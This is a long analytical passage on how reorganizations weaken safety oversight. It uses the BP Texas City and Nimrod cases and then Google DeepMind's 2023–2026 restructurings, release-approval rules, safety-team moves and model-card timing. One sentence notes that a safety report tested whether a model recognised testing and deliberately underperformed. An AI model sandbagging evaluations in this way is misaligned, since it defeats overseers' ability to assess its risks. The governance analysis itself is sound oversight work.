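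The evidence that the merger contributed is strongest for staffing and training. The chief executive set the 25% target as part of a strategy for the newly merged company, and the refinery's plans for meeting it included the training cuts. BP combined the two control-room positions in the same year. Amoco might eventually have made similar cuts, but probably not as quickly.

Even a second operator might not have prevented the explosion. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and crews had come to treat this as normal. A rested colleague with time to compare the flows would have made the explosion less likely, but could also have treated the high level as normal.

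The argument about the central safety group is plausible but harder to test. The board concluded that the changes had weakened accountability and the management of process safety, partly by applying Philley's general observations about mergers to Texas City. The Telos consultants' testimony is more direct because they had studied the refinery before the explosion, but they were describing years of turnover, not only the merger.

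The board concluded that the explosion "would have been less likely to occur" if BP had reviewed the safety implications of its changes to personnel, policy and organization. This is a weaker claim than saying the merger caused the disaster, and it is a reasonable reading of the evidence. But BP did review the changes in the control room, twice, and then failed to carry out the main recommendation. A review would have done little good if managers were free to ignore its findings.

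The refinery already had a dangerous stack and a long history of saving money on safety. The merger therefore looks like an aggravating cause, since it sped up the cuts and removed people who might have resisted them. Cost pressure alone could have caused the same accident, perhaps later.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British surveillance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot air pipe in Nimrod XV230 and started a fire in midair. All 14 service personnel on board died, according to the official inquiry, as excerpted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider issues behind the loss, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

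The Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with two companies, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave called the work a "lamentable job" that missed key dangers, as reported in The Independent's *MoD cost-cutting blamed for Nimrod deaths*. He found that the ministry had accepted the safety case in large part because of a series of reorganizations after the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998.

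A chapter of his report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes three trends at the ministry, all under severe financial pressure. The ministry moved from organizing people by function to organizing them by project. It merged separate bodies into larger and larger ones, which served all three armed services and managed equipment over its whole life. It also outsourced to industry more of the work that military personnel had traditionally done.

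Each trend could weaken attention to airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. In a functional organization, safety engineers usually answer to a senior member of their own profession, but in a project organization they may answer to a manager who must also meet a budget and a schedule. Leaders of larger bodies must divide their attention among more issues, and outsourcing makes officials more dependent on what contractors tell them.

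Haddon-Cave concluded that financial pressure had driven a "cascade" of organizational changes, which diluted the airworthiness system and distracted people from safety. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that these problems had impaired the project team, the oversight of its work and the culture around it while the team was preparing the safety case. A former senior officer told him that in the 1990s an ambitious officer had to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 the budget mattered instead.

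The physical hazard lay in the fuel and hot-air systems of an aging aircraft and, as at Texas City, the reorganizations did not create it. BAE Systems also bears a large share of the blame. According to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, Haddon-Cave found that in 2004 the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards". Even a well-organized ministry might have been deceived, although one with more in-house engineering expertise would have had a better chance of noticing the gaps.

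Later critics dispute when the decline began. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that a policy of running down the airworthiness system was already under way before 1998, and that Haddon-Cave ignored audits and senior officials who had said so. If the critics are right, the ministry's failures lasted longer than the review suggests, and the reorganizations after 1998 continued a decline that had started for other reasons. The review's chapter on the reforms cites a July 1998 report by a Nimrod airworthiness team, so people were examining the aircraft's safety before the reforms could have had much effect.

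In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how the government would carry out the review's recommendations. According to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), the plans included a new military aviation authority, changes to the management of airworthiness and a different relationship with industry. The government was thus responding to a harmful series of reorganizations with another one, this time designed around safety.

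### What the cases say about the four premises

Both investigations support the premise that reorganizations alter or remove safety roles, but their support for the premise that controls depend on particular people is more qualified. The Chemical Safety Board cites a ranking of safeguards in which procedures are the least reliable kind and equipment such as flares is more reliable. A properly sized flare system would have protected the contractors at Texas City no matter who was in the control room. Controls may depend more on particular people at AI companies, where release reviews rely largely on judgment.

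Texas City also supports the premise that companies seldom check a reorganization beforehand. The board cited a 2002 survey of American chemical processing companies by Keen, West and Mannan, in which only 44% covered organizational change in their procedures for reviewing changes. The board asked an industry body to write guidance on checking mergers, budget cuts and changes of staff.

The last premise, that the resulting gap stays hidden until a demanding case arrives, fits the Nimrod better than Texas City. The Nimrod's safety case falsely reassured officials about dangers it had failed to identify. At Texas City, operators, auditors and consultants had repeatedly described the problems, and the refinery's leaders, who could have closed many of the gaps, had accepted the findings. But no recent catastrophe had made the danger seem urgent, and the low injury rate made it easier to wait.

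In both cases, safety specialists lost influence over people with budgets to meet. BP combined two companies but dispersed their process safety staff, while the Ministry of Defence built larger organizations in which airworthiness became less prominent. A merger that gave such specialists direct access to senior executives could have had the opposite effect, so neither case settles whether consolidation is good for safety.

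Two cases chosen because they ended in disaster are also a poor guide to how often reorganizations cause harm. Both investigations looked for organizational causes from the start. The Chemical Safety Board modeled its inquiry on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had emphasized such causes, and the government had asked Haddon-Cave to examine the wider issues. Neither inquiry compared its subject with a large group of similar organizations that reorganized without an accident. The closest comparison is among BP's own refineries. BP acquired four of its five American refineries through mergers, and all four had problems with process safety, but only Texas City suffered a disaster on this scale.

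## Who may release a model at Google, 2023 to 2026

Before the Texas City explosion, two reviews called for a second control-room operator, and managers followed the advice only in part. The reviewers did their work but could not make managers comply. Release reviewers at an AI company can be in the same position, so it matters what authority each of them has. Google reorganized its AI research in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and its published documents partly show who could release a model at each stage.

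### Four forms of decision right

A decision right over a release can take four forms:

- A person with the right to propose can put a model forward for release.
- A person with the right to advise can give an opinion, which the decision-maker may disregard.
- A person with a veto can stop a release that would otherwise go ahead.
- A person with the right to approve must consent before a release can go ahead.

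A right to approve releases and a right to veto them can each keep a model from the public, but they have different effects when the holder does nothing. A release that needs approval has to wait, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Reorganizations make inaction more likely because they can leave a post empty or a committee without a chair. Under a veto rule, the model can then be released without that check.

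The right to approve a release is a weaker safeguard when the person who holds it is poorly informed. In the invented example of the North and South laboratories, the executive had to approve the release and did so believing that one of the laboratories would run the biology test.

Companies usually reserve their strictest reviews for models that pass some threshold or count as new, so whoever classifies a model may also decide how much review it gets.

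Published documents describe who has the formal right to release or block a model, but practice can differ. For example, a committee may never use its formal veto, or a respected adviser may be able to block a release without having one.

### The 2023 merger and the gap it left

DeepMind and the Brain team had separate leaders until April 20, 2023. When Hassabis announced the merger, he did not explain how either lab had approved releases or which of their review bodies would continue.

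The announcement created one new body, a Scientific Board to oversee the merged division's research progress and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, was to lead it, and Hassabis and four colleagues would choose its members over the following days. Such a board could influence what the laboratory built, but Hassabis did not give it authority over releases.

The merger put the two best-known groups of model builders under one leader, but some model-building teams stayed in Google Research for another year. The Gemini app team was part of Google's search organization, under Prabhakar Raghavan, so the people who built the Gemini models and the people who offered them to the public reported to different executives.

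A journalist's account on techyes (2024) connects this division with a bad release. After the Gemini app gave embarrassing responses in 2024, the journalist's sources at Google said that testing had missed the problems because everyone felt rushed. Google had attached an older image model to the app, instead of using the Gemini model for pictures, to get the feature out faster. The journalist also heard that Hassabis's model builders and Raghavan's organization were poorly aligned with each other.

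This is some of the best evidence in Google's history for consolidation, since a flawed feature reached the public while two organizations shared responsibility for it. But the sources blamed haste first, and a single executive could also rush a release. The borrowed image model also points to a problem that changing reporting lines would not fix. A thorough review of the Gemini model could have missed the fault, because it was in the product built around the model.

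### The consolidation of 2024

After the failure, Hassabis demanded more control and got it, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). In April 2024, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Other parts of Google building on the models would have a single point of access. Pichai also said the company was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

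Both measures could make authority clearer. A product manager would know where to ask for a model, and reviewers could hold every product to the same requirements. Pichai did not say who would set those requirements or who could waive them.

That October the Gemini app team, led by Sissie Hsiao, moved from Raghavan's organization to Hassabis's. The Digital Insider's *Google announces restructuring to accelerate AI initiatives* quotes Pichai as saying that Google had been making changes "to simplify our structures along the way." Hassabis was now in charge of both the model and the best-known product built on it, and could settle disputes that had previously required two organizations to agree. But Google's search engine, which also uses Gemini, stayed outside his division.

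### Councils that advise and a forum that approves

In February 2025 Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework, the Frontier Safety Framework. The text is available in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI governance documents. If tests suggested that a model was nearing a dangerous level of capability, the division would write a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve it. The framework gave three examples:

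- the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work
- the Responsibility and Safety Council, the division's general review group
- Google's Trust & Compliance Council

The third council belonged to Google and the other two to Google DeepMind, so the list included a possible approver from outside the research division. But the framework joined their names with "and/or," which would allow one council to act alone. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the division was carrying out the framework. None of the three had a stated role in approving releases. A model that had reached a dangerous threshold could be generally released only if an unnamed governance body found the safety case adequate.

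Elsewhere, Google DeepMind describes its two councils mainly as advisers. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in April that the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyzes risks and makes recommendations. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as of March 2026, also advises the teams whose projects it evaluates. A council that advises on most projects could still approve the occasional response plan. These descriptions do not establish whether either council could stop a release.

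Version 3.0, published as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in September, replaced the names of all three councils with an "appropriate governance function" that had to accept the safety case, so outsiders could no longer tell who might be applying the requirement. Version 2.0 had required acceptance before general release. Version 3.0 required it before any release outside the company and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale use by Google's own staff. It left out an earlier passage about pausing deployment or further development, but Google still could not release a model past a threshold without an accepted safety case.

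The clearest public statement came five months later in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases." Applications built on the models go through other channels, including centralized expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. Google therefore still reviews models and products separately, even where the two teams share an executive. Separate reviews can help, because a product reviewer may catch something a model reviewer missed. They can also allow another mistake like the one with the borrowed image model if each group assumes the other has checked a component.

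Google's description of the forum does not identify its chair or members, or explain how it settles disagreements. That last point could matter a great deal. Suppose a forum has five members, and each would independently object to a certain dangerous model 30% of the time and to a certain safe model 5% of the time. The forum's voting rule then has a large effect on what it stops:

| Rule | Chance of stopping the dangerous model | Chance of stopping the safe model |
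|---|---|---|
| Any member can block a release | 83% | 23% |
| The chair decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| At least three members must object | 16% | 0.1% |

A five-member forum could let any member veto a release, or let the chair decide with advice from the other four. The numbers are invented, and real members would discuss the model and influence one another. Still, a reorganization could change a forum's decision rule without changing its name or members, and this could have a larger effect than replacing several people.

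Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety and security. The council gives safety concerns a route to directors, which would have helped the Ministry of Defence's engineers before the loss of the Nimrod. But the council's role is advisory, and Google does not describe it as having a part in approving individual models.

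### The governance rules of version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17 and still listed it as the latest version in July, shortly before the change of leadership. It was the first version since the councils' names disappeared to have a section on governance. According to that section, which is one short paragraph, Google has a comprehensive governance structure, has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risk, and conducts legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The section does not name any person or committee.

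Under the framework, Google tests whether a new frontier model has reached any capability thresholds before its first outside release. Version 3.1 has two levels of threshold, one for severe harm and a new, lower one for harm that is significant but not severe. A model below all of them counts as acceptable. If a model has reached one, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, with a safety case if the threshold is for severe harm. The governance function must then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

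Read together with the progress report, the framework implies this rule for an ordinary public release:

release allowed = forum approves AND (no threshold reached OR governance function accepts the remaining risk).

Both bodies have a right to approve, so a vacancy should stop a release, which is a strength of Google's rules during a reorganization. The rules are weaker in how they determine whether a model has reached a threshold, because if testers wrongly conclude that it has not, the governance function need not consider the model at all. The framework does not specify who makes that finding, and it states that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis."

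Google also has to classify updates. A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. For small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, the governance function can accept the risk without a full assessment. These exceptions are sensible because repeating every test for a trivial update would waste the testers' time, but they give considerable power to whoever decides that an update is minor.

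Google's documents do not make clear whether the Launch Review forum is itself the governance function. If it is, one group decides whether a model past a threshold is ready and whether it is safe enough, possibly at the same meeting and with the launch date in mind. If the two are separate, the model needs two approvals.

A member of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reviewed the new version of the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considered it an improvement overall, mainly because of its lower thresholds and stronger security, but called the governance section thin because it left out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted firmer commitments on when outside experts would take part. According to a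 footnote, the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind," which may or may not reflect a change in who applies it.

There is a case for the general wording. A framework that named committees would become outdated whenever Google renamed or combined them, and staff might then follow rules that no longer matched the company's structure. Google can also give employees a detailed list of decision-makers without publishing it. But a phrase like "appropriate governance function" remains accurate after almost any reorganization, including one that replaces an independent committee with a single manager, so nobody outside the company could detect the change by comparing versions of the framework.

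### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, until then the division's chief technology officer, took charge of the division as senior vice president. Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and that Hassabis would advise the division's leaders on models and research. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports.

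Pichai's reasons were to free Hassabis to work on the future of AGI, in a role the two had long discussed, and to speed up frontier work. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* notes that Google did not attribute the change to its delayed models.

Several accounts suggest that the new titles mostly confirmed an existing arrangement. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who said that Hassabis had been handing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and was not forced out. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. The Information argued that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the division day to day.

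Three Google engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They thought replacing a chief executive with a senior vice president would partly absorb the laboratory into the rest of Google. One called the change a small step in a continuing trend, and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) also describes DeepMind losing more of its autonomy. Two of its sources said staff learned at a meeting on August 6 that some teams would move from the division into corporate Google.

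A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View. The spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the division's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The denial is hard to accept for Gemini. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View during the previous year, along with oversight of Gemini, according to Constantin. The executive in charge of Google's most important models now works at headquarters and reports to the chief executive. The spokesperson may be right about research, but a laboratory can be free to choose its research topics while somebody elsewhere decides which models to release. The engineers' account is also limited, since it comes from a few anonymous people in a large division.

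Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the Launch Review forum or any of the councils in their messages, so it is unclear whether the change of leadership altered these bodies' chairs, members or powers. Ibrahim, King and Legg may have kept their positions on the councils. There is some doubt about King, the vice president for responsibility, because DIGITIMES reported that Google planned to move a responsibility team out of the division a few weeks later. If King's post moved too, a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council would no longer work in the division whose projects the council evaluates.

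The table below covers the four periods. "Unclear" marks a right that these documents do not clearly assign. The entries under "Propose" are inferences from who built the models and products.

| Period | Propose | Advise | Veto | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 20, 2023 | DeepMind and Google Research, separately | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| After the 2023 merger | Google DeepMind; teams still in Google Research; the app team in the search organization | Scientific Board, on research direction | Unclear | Unclear |
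| After the 2024 moves | Google DeepMind's model and app teams | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council; AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions | Unclear | Launch Review forum, by February 2026; an unnamed governance body for models past a threshold |
| After August 5, 2026 | The same teams, under Kavukcuoglu | Hassabis; the same councils, if they continue | Unclear | The same forum and governance body, if they continue; chairs and members unclear |

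### Whether authority became simpler or less clear

Management became simpler. In early 2024 Google's model builders and the Gemini app team were spread across Google DeepMind, Google Research and the search organization. By the end of that year Hassabis ran nearly all of them. The August 2026 change then gave formal authority to Kavukcuoglu, who by most accounts was already using it. In the year before, an employee who objected to a Gemini release might reasonably have been unsure whether to go to Hassabis, who had the title, or to Kavukcuoglu, who did much of the work. This should now be clearer.

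The staff complaints are consistent with this, since a laboratory can have clear lines of authority and little independence. The engineers who spoke to Nolan objected to losing independence, but they seemed sure where the power had gone. There was some confusion on the day of the announcement, when employees in London asked whether Hassabis would keep any real influence.

That question may take time to settle. Hassabis is a founder of the laboratory and a Nobel laureate, so his advice as chair could work like a veto if Kavukcuoglu's staff are reluctant to go against it. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, also has informal authority. In April 2026 he urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees to move faster, according to The Business Times, although the safety framework gives him no role in releases. Neither man's influence is necessarily harmful, but either could mean that a simple organization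 chart doesn't show who actually decides on releases.

The claim that authority became unclear is stronger when it concerns release approval. Version 2.0 of the framework named the councils that might approve a response plan, but the later versions omit them. The progress report partly makes up for this by naming the forum that approves releases. Google removed the councils' names in September 2025, eleven months before Hassabis stepped back, so the August reorganization did not cause the omission. Google's employees may also know who sits on the forum and how it votes.

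A simpler structure has its own risk. The Launch Review forum is part of Google DeepMind, whose head is responsible for releasing competitive models on time. If the forum's members depend on that executive for promotions, they may be slow to refuse a release. Hassabis had the same conflict of interest, but the division no longer has a chief executive between the model builders and Pichai. Hassabis might have used that position to resist pressure from headquarters, though no published rule gave him a personal veto over a release.

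Google has shown that it can hold back an important model, but it did so for commercial reasons. By August 2026 it had delayed its new flagship version of Gemini by two months because internal tests showed the model trailing competitors in areas such as coding, according to The Business Times. Executives have their own motive for waiting in such a case, because a model that performs badly will disappoint customers. A better test of the forum would be a model that was ahead of its competitors and had failed a safety review.

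### The pace of releases afterward

Google DeepMind's releases soon became much more frequent. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, as the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks.

This pace would be consistent with simpler decision-making, but there are other explanations. Nolan reported that Google had begun training Gemini 4 before the change of leadership, and the company was under heavy pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The releases may also reflect work that had built up during the delays. Speed alone does not show whether reviewers were working efficiently or had less time for each model.

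The number of reviews in progress is roughly the rate of releases multiplied by the length of a review. If a full review took six weeks, which is an invented figure, a release every 16 days would mean

42 / 16 ≈ 2.6

reviews under way at any time. A division that had previously reviewed one model at a time would need between two and three times as many testers to give each model the same attention, unless it automated part of the work. If a reorganization took testers away during the same weeks, the shortage would be worse.

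Under Google's framework, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The rules could therefore have required between one and four full capability assessments for the four Gemini 4 models, depending on how Google classified them.

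## What happens to safety reviewers when their team is moved

Google planned to move about 90 of its safety reviewers out of Google DeepMind in early September 2026, a few weeks before the first Gemini 4 model came out. A reorganization can disrupt safety reviewers' work even if they keep their jobs. A release review is interrupted if it ends too late, covers less than it should, or produces findings that nobody with authority will act on. A rushed schedule or the resignation of one key tester can also interrupt a review.

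### How a review can be interrupted

The simplest interruption to a safety review is a delay. Reviewers take longer while they learn new jobs and reporting lines, the launch date does not change, and the results arrive after the public has started using the model. The company can still add safeguards or withdraw an app at that point.

A review can also skip a test, as happened with the biology test in the example of North and South. This is usually worse than a delay, because nobody is waiting for the result, so nobody notices it is missing.

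In other cases the reviewers still run every test, but they no longer have the latest version of the model or regular contact with its builders. As a result, they may test a weaker version than the one the company releases, or they may not know what to look for. An engineer might tell a colleague down the hall that a new training run has made the model much better at chemistry, while a tester in another part of the company hears nothing about it.

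The loss of experienced staff is harder to notice. Drawing out a model's full ability takes skill, so if the best testers leave, their replacements may get lower scores from the same model on the same tests, which would make the model look safer than it is.

Reviewers may do excellent work but report it to a manager who can no longer delay a release. Process safety staff lost influence in a similar way after BP merged with Amoco.

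| Interruption | Public evidence that would reveal it | Another explanation for the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late review | Test results dated after the release | The company was slow to publish results it already had |
| Skipped test | A risk that earlier reports covered is missing from the new one | The new version counts as the same model and needs no new assessment |
| Lost access | Testers say that they had an old version, or too little time | Builders often finish the final version just before release |
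| Lost experience | Departures of known testers; easier or fewer tests | Ordinary turnover; automated testing |
| Nobody able to act | A release that went ahead over a recorded objection | The decision-maker considered the objection and disagreed |

If the company publishes dated documents, outsiders can use them to detect late reviews and skipped tests. They usually learn of other problems, such as testers losing access or influence, only when employees talk. A clean public record is therefore fairly good evidence that no major test was skipped, but weak evidence that the testers kept their access and influence.

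### Google's responsibility teams since 2024

Google has previously housed reviewers in global affairs, the unit that handles its lobbying and public policy. The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) worked in a compliance office within that unit and checked internal projects against Google's AI principles. In January 2024, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, so outsiders could not tell who would finish any reviews already under way.

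When Pichai announced in April 2024 that the Responsible AI teams were moving into Google DeepMind, he wrote that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing. Google therefore placed some reviewers with the model builders and others in a central department at about the same time.

Google's 2026 plan would move DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team away from the people who build the models. This may not be the group that Pichai moved in 2024. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the plan after reviewing the internal email that announced it. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which summarizes Woo's report, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological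 effects of chatbots on users.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES also reported concern inside the company that the team would become less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

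Some members asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. The refusals may have protected reviews in the short term, since the team loses a biology tester whether that person transfers to a research group or resigns. But people who cannot move within a company may leave it. Morale in the division was already poor after the leadership change on August 5. "A lot of people are quite upset by it," one engineer told Fortune (2026).

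Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* adds that the team would keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources, and that other safety teams, which cover model behavior, privacy and security, would remain in the division. These details deserve less confidence because the article is unsigned and lists no references. If they are correct, the move would do less damage, since testers need a great deal of computing power to run a large model thousands of times, and colleagues who stayed behind could pass on news. But testers also need to know which new abilities to look for, and they can't learn that from access to computing power alone.

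The dated accounts of the plan come from the last week of August, before the move was due, so they do not show whether Google carried it out on schedule or changed the terms after staff objected.

### Closeness and distance

Both moves are defensible. Reviewers who work beside the builders can test a model during training and propose changes while they are still easy to make. They also hear about problems informally. Esso's plant at Longford lost this kind of contact when the company moved its engineers to Melbourne.

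The drawback of keeping reviewers inside a research division is that they share its boss and its deadlines. A tester in another part of the company has less reason to fear that reporting a bad result will hurt their chances of promotion. Placing testers in global affairs may have a further advantage, because staff who have to explain Google's models to governments have a reason to want accurate test results.

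Staff expected the move to global affairs to make them less independent, even though it would separate them from the people whose work they judge. Their fear makes sense if global affairs itself would put new pressure on them. A lobbying unit may prefer results that support the company's position on a bill, or wording that will not alarm a regulator. The move could reduce pressure from the launch schedule while increasing pressure to serve the company's political interests.

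A simple calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose the reviewers can stop a dangerous model only if they detect the danger, report it frankly, and report it to somebody who acts. Then

chance of stopping the model = detection × frank reporting × action,

where each term is the chance that the step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. With invented values:

| Position of the team | Detection | Frank reporting | Action | Chance of stopping the model |
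|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the research division | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Outside, with an influential manager | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 44% |
| Outside, with a manager who has little say over releases | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 25% |

In this example, moving the team out makes releases safer as long as the chance of action stays above 0.6. The manager's influence matters as much as the team's own work.

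Google has not said publicly whether global affairs has a seat on the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. BP's experience is a reason for caution. When BP moved the Texas City refinery's process safety department into a service group, the department stopped reporting to the head of the refinery.

A company can give testers both access and independence by letting them work beside the builders every day while someone outside the division decides their pay and promotion. It can also keep one team inside the division and another outside, which costs more. If the Daily News account is right, Google may end up with something like the second arrangement, although the teams that stay would cover different risks from the one that leaves.

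### Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023, Meta went further than Google and broke up its Responsible AI team. The Information reported that most members would join the group building generative AI products and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

Reviewers who are dispersed among product groups work directly with the people building the systems, and may catch problems that a separate team would have found too late. But they also adopt the product group's goals and report to its managers, and when they meet resistance, they no longer have a team leader who can escalate their concerns. Each may also assume that a former colleague is covering a particular risk.

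Interruptions to safety reviews are especially hard to detect after a team is dispersed. Once a 90-person team no longer exists, outsiders can't ask whether it still has 90 people and still publishes its test results. Meta's dispersal therefore shows how a company can remove a group of reviewers while keeping most of its members, but it is not evidence that a particular review failed.

### Release dates and safety documents

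Google's published documents allow a partial test of whether reviews suffered. Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its frontier safety tests in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. If moving reviewers delays their work, then after a move these documents should tend to appear later relative to each model's release.

The clearest delay came well before the 2026 plan. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that it still had no model card, which made the card at least nine days late. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the U.S. government and at an international summit. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, shows an update to the card on June 27, 2025, but the first version may have appeared much earlier.

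By the time of that launch, the Responsible AI teams had been inside Google DeepMind for almost a year, but working close to the model builders had not guaranteed prompt publication. Google published more promptly for Gemini 3 Pro later that year. The model card is dated November 18, 2025, the day the model was released, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month.

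The first Gemini 4 model, Argon, is harder to judge because Google released it in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30 as "rolling out soon." The first users were selected cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind program, who got access without the usual guardrails, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google published an account of its safety work, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on October 13, which is also the date on the model's card.

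| Model | First release outside Google | Safety documents | Gap | Location of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | No card by April 9 | At least nine days | Responsible AI teams in Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Card on November 18; framework report the same month | None for the card | Responsible AI teams in Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, to selected defenders | Card and safety post on October 13; full report the same month | 13 days from the announcement, but fewer or none from wider release | 90-person team in global affairs, if the move went ahead |

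The 13 days could have several explanations. Google may have finished its tests before September 30 and needed two weeks to write up the results, or it may have held back a finished report until more people could use the model. It may also have given the defenders access while some tests continued. The review itself would have been late only in this last case, and Google's framework might have allowed the delay under the exception for small releases to trusted testers.

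A late cybersecurity review would still have mattered. Kovacs reported that Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The defenders were therefore getting a powerful tool with fewer safeguards. Vetting users reduces the risk of misuse but does not replace testing the model.

There is better evidence that Google did not skip the main tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That section includes threat models, assessments against both of the framework's threshold levels, and independent outside testing. It also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The 90-person team tests for these risks, so somebody was still doing that work.

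The report also covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, more broadly than before. Google assessed Argon against thresholds for this risk, whereas its framework took only an exploratory approach to misalignment at the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report. A long report can still rest on weak tests, and its length and headings don't show how experienced the testers were. The outside testing is reassuring because moving a team within Google would not directly affect testers at another organization, although they still depend on Google for access to the model.

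The index lists no cards for the other Gemini 4 models, but this proves little because the newest entry is dated November 5, almost two weeks before Google released Gemini 4 Neon. A model may also lack a card because of how Google classifies it. For example, the index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote.

The overall rate of model card publication shows no obvious break. The index contains six cards dated September 1 to November 5, 2026, and nine from the 66 days before that, including cards for music and robotics models. If each of the 15 cards were equally likely to fall in either period, the later period would have six or fewer about 30% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The count is rough because an update replaces a card's earlier date and related models often get their cards on the same day.

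### Whether the move explains the timing

These dates do not show whether the 2026 move delayed or otherwise harmed Google's reviews. Argon is the only model whose documents can be compared with its release after the planned move, and one model is too few to show a pattern. Much of the testing may also have happened under the old structure, since Google had started training Gemini 4 before the August leadership change.

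Several other things changed between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Argon. Google rewrote its safety framework twice, and California's Senate Bill 53 legally required it to follow the published version. Google was behind on its flagship model in 2026, which gave it a commercial reason to hurry. Argon's documents appeared fairly promptly, but that may reflect the new law, and reviews might have gone even better had the team stayed in place. If the documents had been months late, any of these changes could have contributed.

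It is also hard to say when the effects of the move should begin. Reviewers may have lost time to meetings and job searches as soon as the email went out in August, so even cards from before September could reflect some disruption. Other effects would come too late for a report written in October, such as the loss of a tester who leaves in the spring because of the move. HSE warns that the consequences of a reorganization can take six months to a year to emerge, so many of them may not appear until 2027.

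The delay in publishing safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro is evidence that keeping reviewers near the builders is not enough to get these documents out on time. But closeness did not necessarily cause the delay, because Google published promptly for Gemini 3 Pro with the same teams in the same division.

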